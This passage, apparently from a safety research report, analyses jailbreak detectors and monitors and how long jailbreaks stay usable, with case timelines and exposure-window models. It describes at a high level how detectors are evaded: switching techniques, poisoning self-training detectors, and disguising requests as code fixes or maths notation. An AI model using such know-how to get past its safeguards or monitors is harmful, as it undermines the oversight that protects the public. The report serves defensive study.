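1. The monitor only considers prompts that have already produced a harmful answer, according to OpenAI's moderation tool. This keeps the cost down.

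2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. It did this correctly 95% of the time.

3. The monitor combines the suspected jailbreak with ten known harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small test model.

4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a universal jailbreak.

Counting types of harm, rather than harmful answers, prevents a common mistake. The test model sometimes answers the original request again instead of the new one. All ten answers are then harmful in the same way, so the prompt scores one instead of ten.

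At a false positive rate of 1%, the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreak attempts, while active monitoring missed 18.5%. Many of the attempts that active monitoring missed hadn't worked. Of the jailbreaks that had obtained a harmful answer, it missed 4.1%.

The ranking reversed on unfamiliar attacks, where active monitoring did better than self-training. The researchers tested both methods on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated ways of generating jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Among the prompts that obtained harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG attacks and the self-trained detector caught 14%. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51% and 10%. A self-training detector would therefore add about nine in ten such AutoDAN prompts to its training data as harmless. This is the paper's strongest evidence against relying on self-training alone.

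The paper also reports that active monitoring could detect 75% of the harmful jailbreaks that the trained detector missed on the ordinary dataset. This is weak evidence because the detector missed only about seven prompts (0.2% of roughly 3,500 jailbreaks). If 57% of those produced harmful answers, the 75% figure means that active monitoring caught three of four prompts. The tests on GCG and AutoDAN used 2,800 prompts and are a much better reason to use both methods.

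Active monitoring starts only after at least one person has received a harmful answer. It also depends on a moderation tool recognising that answer, so disguised output could defeat it. It might also miss a jailbreak that works on a more capable model but not on the small test model. Some of its false alarms were harmless texts containing sensitive words, such as a summary of research on how parents learn about child abuse. The researchers thought the false positive rate was probably too high for automatic retraining and suggested showing the results to human analysts.

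### Other ways to notice that something is new

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, ask whether a run of attack prompts comes from any method the developer already knows. They look at the main model's internal representation of each prompt and measure how far it lies from typical examples of each known attack. This gives a p-value for each known method, which is roughly the share of that method's own examples that are at least as unusual. Their test then calculates

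evidence of a new method = the lowest value, across all known methods, of the average of −log(p) over the last ten prompts

Because the method takes the lowest value, one good match is enough to prevent an alarm, so attackers who switch between known methods shouldn't trigger it for long. The alarm goes off if the evidence stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. This version detected only 45.8% of new sources, and another that used the whole history of the stream detected 64.8%. Both are still useful additions to an existing guard, since adding either one escalated a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the successful jailbreaks for stricter review before the model answered. The test assumes that attack prompts arrive as a separate stream, from one source at a time, which is much tidier than real traffic.

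Leong instead monitored a classifier's scores and raised an alarm when their overall distribution changed. The monitor detected 86.8% of changes, after about 40 prompts on average. But these changes were easy to detect because the reference stream was harmless and the changed streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts. One person using a new jailbreak among thousands of ordinary users would hardly affect the distribution. Mixed traffic also increased false alarms more than fivefold unless the monitor was recalibrated on representative prompts.

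### Does gradual drift describe attackers today?

Piet and colleagues studied handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that others could reuse, and assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it. These conditions favour gradual change, because people on a forum copy whatever works and adjust it slightly. An attacker trying to beat a particular detector has a reason to switch to a very different jailbreak, and one who knows that the detector trains on its own labels could deliberately feed it misleading prompts. By 2026, AISI had an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, so very different jailbreaks may also have become easier to produce.

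There is some independent evidence that ordinary users' jailbreaks change slowly. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed a sample from over 2 million conversations. They found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations, and that the complexity and toxicity of users' messages in WildChat stayed about the same over time. However, they defined jailbreaks by toxic language, so a polite request for help with a virus wouldn't count. Attacks can also change completely without becoming more complex. Creo and colleagues call the situation fragile, because researchers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that ordinary users then copy.

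Tests on unfamiliar material suggest that detectors can lose far more than five percentage points. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) repeatedly trained classifiers on 17 of 18 datasets and tested them on the one left out. The usual method of testing on held-back prompts from the training datasets had overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. (AUC is the chance, out of 100, that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt.) In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guards on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The most accurate guard overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while another lost only 6.5 points. Neither study tracked a detector over time, and about half of Young's new prompts posed as business or research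 requests, which may be harder to judge whenever they were written. The studies are therefore better evidence of what happens after a sudden change than of how often such changes occur.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of *JailbreaksOverTime* for 2025 or 2026. The closest is Ming and colleagues' study of a Sangfor guard that went live on 30 March 2026. By June it had faced 15 new threats, nearly two a week. On six of them, the original guard had F1 scores between 22 and 84 out of 100, compared with 77 to 94 on general safety benchmarks. These results show that serious gaps can appear within three months, but they don't measure how much the guard had deteriorated overall, because the company selected these threats for getting through.

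Sangfor's scores also show that retraining on one threat helps little with the next. On jailbreaks disguised as mathematical notation, the original guard scored 58. It scored 69 after five rounds of retraining on other threats, and 97 after a round on that technique. For gambling requests, three rounds on other threats raised the score from 52 to 60, and a round on gambling raised it to 99. Retraining kept up with the threats that somebody had found and labelled correctly. That may be why Sangfor still has a person confirm each new threat before the system trains on it. The company says it accepts the delay to keep the training examples clean and make the system harder to poison.

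## How long do jailbreaks stay usable in practice?

Nobody knows how long a typical jailbreak stays usable, because developers don't routinely publish when they learned of one and when they fixed it. The dated cases range from about three days to 21 months, though the 21-month figure depends on one researcher's claim. Building a fix is often quick. Sangfor retrains its guard within a day, and Anthropic says adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days. The longest delays involve unanswered reports, arguments about whether a finding was serious, and fixes that may not have lasted.

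### Where the time goes

An exposure window usually starts with undetected use. Then someone has to report the jailbreak to the right team, which has to decide how serious it is (triage), and the developer has to build a fix and roll it out to all users. The developer also needs to check that the fix blocks variants, or an attacker can reopen the window with a small change.

The stage of undetected use is the hardest to date, because developers can't record when it starts and most misusers keep quiet. A Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim publicized his work because he had something to sell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes research by the security company Cato Networks, which followed his posts. He published a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus on March 31, 2026, and by June 21 he was advertising a hacking tool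 built on those jailbreaks. Sellers exaggerate, and the dates don't prove that every technique worked throughout, but jailbreaks posted openly on the forum in March were apparently still good enough to sell 82 days later. Trim also said he had bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4, so a ban would have cost him very little.

Some jailbreaks stop working because a new model happens to resist them, even though the developer never heard about them. In *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, the security company 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks against one Anthropic release, 91 against a later one and 11 against Fable 5 on its first day. If 0DIN tried the same collection each time, about 30% of the jailbreaks stopped working at one release and 88% of the remainder at the next. These are the company's own figures, and it had much less time to test Fable 5 than the older models,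 so the 88% figure is probably too high. Developers also tend to keep selling older models, so an attacker can keep using an old jailbreak on a less capable model.

A report may never reach the right team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a report to the address that SpaceXAI's bug bounty rules give for model problems. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their article ten months later, he had still received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him, so the ten months don't show how long the jailbreak worked.

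Almost no dates for triage are public. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before launch, and he has personal contacts at others. Even so, he says companies dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. The delay over the flaw that LayerX reported to Anthropic seems to have come from deciding whether to fix it at all.

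Rollout is probably the shortest stage when the developer hosts the model, because users don't have to install anything. Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 on June 30 and brought the model back on its own products the next day. It promised only to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible.

Developers report least about the stage where they check whether a fix also stops variants of a jailbreak. Anthropic's announcement of the new Fable 5 classifier gave a figure for the technique in Amazon's report but none for altered versions. Attackers can have many alternatives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Fixing one of those jailbreaks would hardly have slowed an attacker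 who had the rest.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The best-dated case is Fable 5, but the model's 18-day suspension is not an exposure window, because nobody could use the model during it.

- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. It gives Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.
- Within days: A jailbreaker known as Pliny posts an alleged bypass of Fable 5, and Anthropic disputes it.
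- June 12: The US government, which has learned of the Amazon researchers' report, imposes export controls on both models. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives after 5 pm and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026). Anthropic suspends both models for everyone.
- The following days: More than a hundred security experts ask the government to reverse the decision.
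- June 26: The government allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations.
- June 30: The government lifts the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic announces the new classifier.
- July 1: Fable 5 returns worldwide.

Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. It said that some of the posted answers hadn't come from the model and that others contained information anyone could find, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that nobody had independently verified either side's account at the time.

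Accounts differ much less about what the Amazon researchers did than about whether it was a jailbreak. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, the model had refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and after a few more steps it wrote test scripts. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and says she was the only outside expert to read the report, called the research standard defensive work and said no jailbreak had occurred.

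Anthropic treated it as a minor bypass. It said the technique had only got the model to answer almost certainly harmless requests, which the safeguards block as a safety margin. It tested other models on the same task, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in that result. It had also given Moussouris the copy of the report she read, although she said it wasn't paying her, according to an article that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. But the result is easy to check, since several of the models came from other companies and were publicly available.

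Moussouris mainly objected that the government was asking for something no developer could deliver. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and a developer can't remove a model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at fixing bugs. The new classifier's extra false alarms partly support her view. She also argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to Chinese models or ones with downloadable weights. Anthropic similarly thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A rule that allowed only models with no possible jailbreaks would therefore probably remove every model from the market.

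The government's underlying worry was more reasonable than that standard. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and officials feared that Russian or Chinese military intelligence might use the two models. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so a report three days after launch that someone had bypassed them deserved urgent attention. An 18-day suspension is harder to justify if other models on sale could do the same thing.

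For a risk estimate, the relevant exposure window is the three days between Fable 5's launch and its suspension. The technique was usable for at most that long before the model went offline, and the date when the Amazon researchers found it isn't public. Using 18 days would overstate the window sixfold. Three days is also not a measure of Anthropic's normal speed, because without the order the company would probably have left the model running while it built the classifier, and the window could have lasted about three weeks. Even three weeks may be a poor guide to ordinary fixes, because Anthropic spent part of the time reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards.

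Fable 5 launched with a larger safety margin than Anthropic's earlier models. On June 30, Anthropic added a classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. Fable 5 is therefore an example of a developer patching one known technique in a model whose defences were already unusually strict.

### A jailbreak marked as resolved

The longest case began in March 2025, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) told several AI companies about a jailbreak called Inception. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, passes reports of security flaws to the companies affected. The researcher David Kuszmar had found that almost identical wording worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

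In *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) reports that it notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published the notice on April 25, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days to act before the public learned of the flaw. DeepSeek replied after three weeks that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The notice contains no statement from the other six. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it didn't name them or say when they made the changes.

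Kuszmar (2026) described his jailbreaks in the July 2026 IEEE Spectrum article *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. He had found seven, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked both as resolved. According to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, he retried his Inception jailbreak in December, a few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He also said that the company hadn't answered his reports.

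Kuszmar described the jailbreaks to a wide audience in July, but Anthropic had known about Inception for much longer. If the December prompts were the ones CERT/CC had passed on, the latest claimed success came 21 months after the first notice.

The jailbreak may not have worked for the whole 21 months. Anthropic released several models in that time, so an early fix may have worked until a newer model reintroduced the weakness. Kuszmar also reported the December result himself. It isn't clear how dangerous Claude's answers were. The material he got from the various models ranged from petrol bomb recipes to advice on enriching uranium, and CERT/CC rated the jailbreak by itself as low severity. "Resolved" could have meant that Claude no longer gave the worst answers.

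Even so, the case shows why a jailbreak doesn't necessarily stop being usable for good on the date it is fixed. Developers could guard against fixed jailbreaks working again with fairly little effort by keeping every jailbreak they have fixed and testing each new version of the system against all of them.

The intervals in these cases measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless:

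| Case | Time on record | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's new threats, 2026 | 16–24 hours | One round of retraining, after staff have noticed the threat |
| Amazon's technique on Fable 5 | At most 3 days | Launch to suspension |
| The same technique | 18 days | Suspension to announcement of the new classifier |
| Trim's jailbreaks of Claude | 82 days | Public tutorial to advertised product |
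| Barton-Cooper's report to xAI | About 10 months | Report to publication of his complaint, with no reply from staff |
| Inception on Claude | About 21 months | First notice to latest claimed success, perhaps with a working fix in between |

The sample is also skewed because journalists and researchers write about jailbreaks that cause a scandal or stay usable for a long time. They seldom cover jailbreaks that a developer quietly patches within days, or those that a criminal uses and nobody else has found.

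### How reporting channels change the window

A jailbreak that testers find and the developer fixes before launch has no exposure window. Developers have put a lot of work into finding jailbreaks before launch. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists internal red-teaming, paid bug bounties and testing by AISI and CAISI, and notes that Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours on its January 2026 defences without finding a universal jailbreak. After launch, the developer depends much more on strangers being able and willing to report the jailbreaks they find.

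Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting a jailbreak, so someone who already has a working one faces a long delay. Some programmes are open for only a month or two. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

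Google says that fixing problems such as jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these tools, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither gave them a way to describe the jailbreak or any assurance that someone would act. They also reject Google's explanation, pointing to rapid response methods.

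Google has a point about some attacks, such as the reconstruction attacks that led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers. But a slow repair is a reason to want the report sooner, because once the company knows about the attack, it can ban accounts, watch for the technique or restrict the affected capability while engineers work on a fix.

Non-disclosure agreements can shorten or lengthen the time a jailbreak stays usable. They stop a finder from publishing a jailbreak while it still works, which protects everyone. However, the agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic extend well beyond the repair period, and Anthropic's covers even resolved jailbreaks unless the company consents to disclosure. Some researchers refuse to sign and post on X instead, while others may say nothing. An agreement without an end date also removes the deadline pressure found in ordinary software security, where the finder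 can publish after an embargo of a few months.

The agreements are a particular problem for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. A researcher who reports one to OpenAI under its bounty may not be allowed to tell Google as well, so OpenAI could patch the jailbreak while it still works on other companies' models. Inception worked on eight services, and CERT/CC was able to warn seven companies about it because no single company controlled the report.

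The companies also grade the reports themselves, often against criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages them to understate severity, since a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing for a company that advertises its safeguards. A low grade then delays the fix. They add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports at all, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. This is a plausible explanation for SpaceXAI's silence, but having too few staff to answer reports would produce the same result.

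After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel doesn't pay for submissions, and Anthropic itself has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate option may sell jailbreaks on the black market. The company also said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock, which should shorten the wait before triage. Its channel for biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks remains under the old rules.

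Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports all year, publish its grading criteria, limit non-disclosure agreements to the dangerous details and share jailbreaks with competitors. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, that would grade reports, notify all affected companies at once and set an embargo. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Both men have a stake in this, since one has had a report ignored and the other runs an organisation that finds jailbreaks. The figures would still help anyone who estimates misuse risk, because most of the inputs for estimating how long a jailbreak stays usable are guesses.

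The definitions would matter a great deal. If the statistics covered only jailbreaks that a developer had fixed, a company could improve its average by ignoring the difficult ones, and a report that had gone unanswered for ten months would be left out. The statistics would need to include unfixed jailbreaks and the time since each was reported. Someone would also need to retest each fix, preferably on later models too, or Inception would be counted as successfully fixed. The figures would still measure time only from the report, so they would omit earlier undetected use, which may be the longest stage.

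### Deciding what to fix first

A developer that receives more jailbreak reports than its engineers can handle at once has to prioritize them. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft method for doing this, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

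The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for answers at the level of a domain expert, or ones that greatly speed up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
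- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It is highest for a published jailbreak and zero for one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no fix in sight, for instance because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model. This is sensible, since a jailbreak that stays open longer gives attackers more time to use it. Another reason is that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others that are still open.

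The rule against lowering a level limits one way of playing down a report, but the developer still chooses the original scores. The score for capability gain is the most open to dispute. On Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon finding would probably score zero for capability gain and therefore count as CJS-0, the lowest level, even though it had taken the model offline for 18 days. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic wrote the scale, ran the tests and had just lost access to its main product over the finding, so an outsider should grade cases like this.

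Two of the four scores can change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model discover Log4Shell at that time, its capability gain would have been high, assuming no other tool could find the vulnerability. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same answer would score zero.

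A jailbreak's discoverability usually rises over time. If a trusted researcher reports a jailbreak in confidence, its discoverability starts at zero and jumps to the maximum when someone posts it publicly. A developer that grades each report only once, on arrival, could therefore still have a jailbreak near the bottom of its queue when it leaks. It could also have engineers working on a jailbreak that no longer gives attackers anything they couldn't get from a free model.

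## How can the time between discovery and fix be modelled?

There are too few dated cases to say how long a typical jailbreak stays usable, but a simple model can show how much that duration matters. Its inputs are how often new jailbreaks reach potential misusers and how long each one stays usable. In this model, faster fixes help a lot against someone who needs the AI system for weeks, but hardly at all against a patient person who needs one answer.

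### Random discoveries and an average window

Suppose universal jailbreaks become available to misusers at random, independently of each other, at a discovery rate of λ a month. Each has an exposure window of W months on average, so the average number open at any moment is λ × W. With random, independent arrivals, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of unconnected events. The chance that none is open is then exp(−λW), so:

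share of time with at least one jailbreak open = 1 − exp(−λW)

Only the average window matters here. It makes no difference whether every jailbreak lasts a week or most last a day and a few last months. (This stops being true once a misuser needs sustained access.)

Nobody seems to have published a real discovery rate, so this example assumes λ = 0.5 per month, or one new jailbreak every two months. If each stays open for a day, at least one is open about 2% of the time. That share rises to about 12% if each stays open for a week (0.25 months), and to about 39% if each stays open for a month.

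Reliability engineers use a different formula for machines that break and get repaired:

share of time broken = average downtime ÷ (average uptime + average downtime)

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) described networked computers in similar terms. A computer is "hardened" when it has every security fix installed and "vulnerable" when at least one is missing, and it typically alternates between the two. For jailbreaks, average uptime is 1/λ, or two months in the example. With a downtime of a week, the repair formula gives 11% instead of 12%, and with a month it gives 33% instead of 39%.

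The repair formula gives a lower result because it assumes that a broken machine can't break again until it is repaired, whereas a second jailbreak can easily appear while the developer is still fixing the first. The two formulas nearly agree when λW is well below 1, because jailbreaks then rarely overlap. They agree exactly if "downtime" means the whole unbroken period with at least one jailbreak open, which averages 1.3 months in the example with one-month windows. A developer that only records how long each fix took should use the exponential formula.

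### What a faster fix buys

Peng and colleagues think that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm, and the model quantifies that argument.

Start with a patient misuser who needs one answer and will wait up to six months for a jailbreak. He succeeds if a jailbreak is already open when he starts, or if one opens while he waits:

chance of meeting an opening in six months = 1 − exp(−λ(6 + W))

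With λ = 0.5 and a window of a week, this is about 96%. A window of half a week lowers it to about 95%. Even a window of a few minutes would leave it at 95%, provided he was watching at the time.

Someone who needs two unbroken weeks of access is in a very different position. Most windows are too short for him. If window lengths follow an exponential distribution, a share exp(−0.5/W) of them last at least two weeks (0.5 months). Counting the windows that open within the six months:

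chance of a long enough window = 1 − exp(−6λ × exp(−0.5/W))

This gives a chance of about 33% when the average window is a week and about 5% when it is half a week. Halving the window cuts this misuser's chances by more than a factor of six, although it had no effect on the patient misuser's.

The table adds two other kinds of misuser and compares faster fixes with rarer discoveries. All the numbers are illustrative.

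| What the misuser needs | λ = 0.5, W = one week | Window halved | Discovery rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer today | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| One answer at some point in six months | 96% | 95% | 79% |
| Two weeks in total, with breaks allowed | 59% | 28% | 29% |
| Two unbroken weeks | 33% | 5% | 18% |

Making discoveries rarer is the only change that does much to reduce the patient misuser's chance of success, and even then the chance stays too high. The developer would have to cut the discovery rate to about one jailbreak every nine months to get it below 50%.

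The row with breaks allowed matters because many real campaigns could probably survive an interruption. A group whose experiment takes three weeks doesn't need the model during those three weeks. Treating every campaign as unbroken would make fast patching look better than it is. (The 59%, 28% and 29% add up the lengths of all the windows and ignore overlaps, which makes them slightly too high.)

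The patient misuser's 96% is also a worst case, because he has to find the jailbreak and get it running while it still works. If that takes him half a week, his chance falls to 84% when the average window is a week, and to 67% when it is half a week. Faster patching therefore helps against one-off harm if the misuser is slow or poorly connected. It helps least against people who follow jailbreak forums every day, and they are also the most likely to try.

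### Why the average can mislead

The drop from 33% to 5% depends heavily on the exponential distribution. Suppose instead that nine windows in ten last one day and the tenth lasts 61 days. The average is still a week. The long windows open at a rate of 0.05 a month, so the chance that at least one opens within six months is about 26%. If the developer then halves every window, the chance stays at 26%, because the long ones still last about 30 days, which is more than enough for a two-week campaign.

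At the other extreme, if every window lasted exactly a week, nobody could get two unbroken weeks except by switching between overlapping jailbreaks.

The known cases look more like the skewed example than the exponential one. Sangfor retrained its guard within a day, while Kuszmar still reported success with Inception after 21 months. If that is the usual pattern, a developer worried about campaigns should focus on the few jailbreaks that stay open for weeks, and an improvement in its average fix time is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. For the same reason, a risk estimate needs the distribution of windows, or at least the share that last longer than the campaign would take.

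### Fixes that also block variants

So far the discovery rate has been a fixed number, but it partly depends on how many variants each fix blocks. Let λ₀ be the rate of original jailbreaks, and suppose each would give rise to four working variants if the developer blocked only the original. If a fix blocks a share g of the variants as well, the total rate is:

λ = λ₀ × (1 + 4(1 − g))

If λ₀ = 0.2 and the window is a week (again illustrative values), then with g = 0 the total rate is one jailbreak a month, and at least one is open about 22% of the time. With g = 0.9, the rate falls to 0.28 a month, and at least one is open about 7% of the time. To get the same improvement only by fixing jailbreaks faster, the developer would have to cut the window from a week to two days.

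In the benchmark, the best defence of Peng and colleagues cut the success of altered attacks by 93.6%. This figure does not determine g, because it is an average over attempts and could describe two different outcomes. In one, 6.4% of the variants work as well as before and the rest fail, so g is 0.936 and some universal jailbreaks survive. In the other, every variant still works, but only on a small fraction of requests. No universal jailbreak is then left, so g is effectively 1 for campaign harm, although someone who needs a single answer can keep trying. A developer could distinguish these outcomes by reporting results for each variant separately.

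The choice of four variants is a bigger problem, because variants are so easy to write. If each original could produce 40 working variants, then even with g = 0.9 the total rate would return to one a month and the open share to 22%. An attacker who tries 40 variants, each with a 10% chance of surviving the fix, has about a 99% chance that at least one works, compared with 34% for four variants. These chances assume that the variants are independent. Real variants share a strategy, so a fix that catches some will tend to catch the others, and the true chance is probably lower.

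The formula also treats variants as if they arrived at random times, but in reality they come in clusters, because people start altering a jailbreak when it becomes known and again when it stops working. Clustering makes the open share an approximation, and it affects campaigns much more than the share suggests. Suppose nothing blocks the variants (g = 0), every window lasts exactly a week, and each variant appears just as the developer closes the one before. Each original then gives attackers five weeks of continuous access. At least one jailbreak is still open 22% of the time, the same as before, but a misuser who needs two unbroken weeks now has a 70% chance that such a run will start within six months. With scattered one-week windows, the misuser would have had to rely on overlaps.

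If all the variants instead appeared together with the original and were fixed a week later, at least one would be open only 5% of the time. So when a developer records jailbreaks, it should note which ones belong to the same family, and model the whole period from the family's first appearance to its last fix as a single window.

### Public and private jailbreaks

The window for misusing a public jailbreak effectively starts at publication, but the window for a private one can start long before the developer learns of it, so it makes sense to model the two separately.

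Suppose 0.4 public jailbreaks appear each month, and the developer fixes each one in a week. Another 0.1 a month are private, and each goes undetected for six months before the developer fixes it in a week. At any given time, there is about a 10% chance that a public jailbreak works and a 46% chance that somebody has a working private one. Halving the time it takes to fix a known jailbreak would lower the public figure to about 5%, but the private figure would still round to 46%. Detecting private jailbreaks after one month instead of six, with fixes still taking a week, would lower the private figure to 12%.

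The two percentages shouldn't simply be added, since a private jailbreak helps only the people who have it. The 10% is the relevant figure for most would-be misusers, while the 46% matters for skilled or well-funded ones, who are fewer but may do more damage.

Peng and colleagues point to one way a developer could learn about private jailbreaks sooner. If most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious finders, their reports will often cover the jailbreaks that misusers have. The developer might also notice a new jailbreak before anyone used it for something dangerous if attackers first tried it on something minor, such as getting the model to swear. Both ideas are plausible, but a careful attacker has good reason to skip the minor test.

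### Evidence from software flaws

Software security has decades of data on this problem, since attackers also exploit flaws that the makers of ordinary programs don't know about. The idea of an exposure window comes from that field. Security expert Bruce Schneier, in an essay excerpted by Linux Today, describes a "window of exposure" that lasts until the maker has patched the flaw and the patch is installed.

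The hidden part of the window, before a flaw is publicly disclosed, can be long. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measured it using records of files downloaded to 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. The study took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw was disclosed. It found such early attacks on 18 flaws, and for 11 of those nobody had previously reported them. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days.

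Those are minimum figures. The 30-month attack first appears in February 2008, when the records begin, so it may have started earlier. The method also missed 24 flaws that Symantec's analysts knew attackers had used in this way, and it could not find flaws that were still secret when the study ended.

Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it, but the direction is clear enough. This supports modelling private and public jailbreaks as separate risks, with private ones used by a few people over a long period and public ones by many people over a short period.

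Because of the surge, multiplying the yearly number of attempts by the open share would badly underestimate how many are made while a jailbreak is available. If a public jailbreak is available 12% of the time, but people make attempts at ten times the usual rate during those periods (an invented figure), then about 58% of all attempts take place while one is available.

Flaws can stay secret for much longer than 8 months if their finders are careful. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presents research by RAND, an American think tank, on 207 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private group that RAND used as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years from the group discovering them to the public learning of them. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years, and a quarter stayed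 secret for more than 9.5 years. An exponential distribution with the same average would put those points at 2.0 and 9.6 years, so it fits the long-lived flaws well but slightly underestimates how many become public early.

The research also measured how often somebody else found and published a flaw that the group was holding. The figure was 0.87% for 90 days, 5.7% for a year and 40% for the full 14 years. These figures need care in a model, because if flaws died at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13% would die each year, more than twice the 5.7%. The difference is probably due to the 5.7% being a median over many one-year periods, which gives little weight to the years when many flaws died at once.

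Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and possibly unusual. It also notes that the dataset measures how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about rival spies finding the same flaw and keeping quiet. Jailbreak data has the same limitation, because a developer can count how often two people report the same jailbreak but not how often two criminals have the same one.

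Ablon gives two possible explanations for a low rediscovery rate. Flaws may be hard to find, in which case fixing one is useful. Or there may be so many that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one offers little protection because attackers have plenty of others. The second explanation currently seems more likely for jailbreaks, given how many universal jailbreaks Barton-Cooper and Gleave report. If so, well-meaning finders will seldom discover the particular jailbreak that a misuser is hiding, and a fix has to cover a whole class of jailbreaks to make much difference.

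### Where the comparison with software fails

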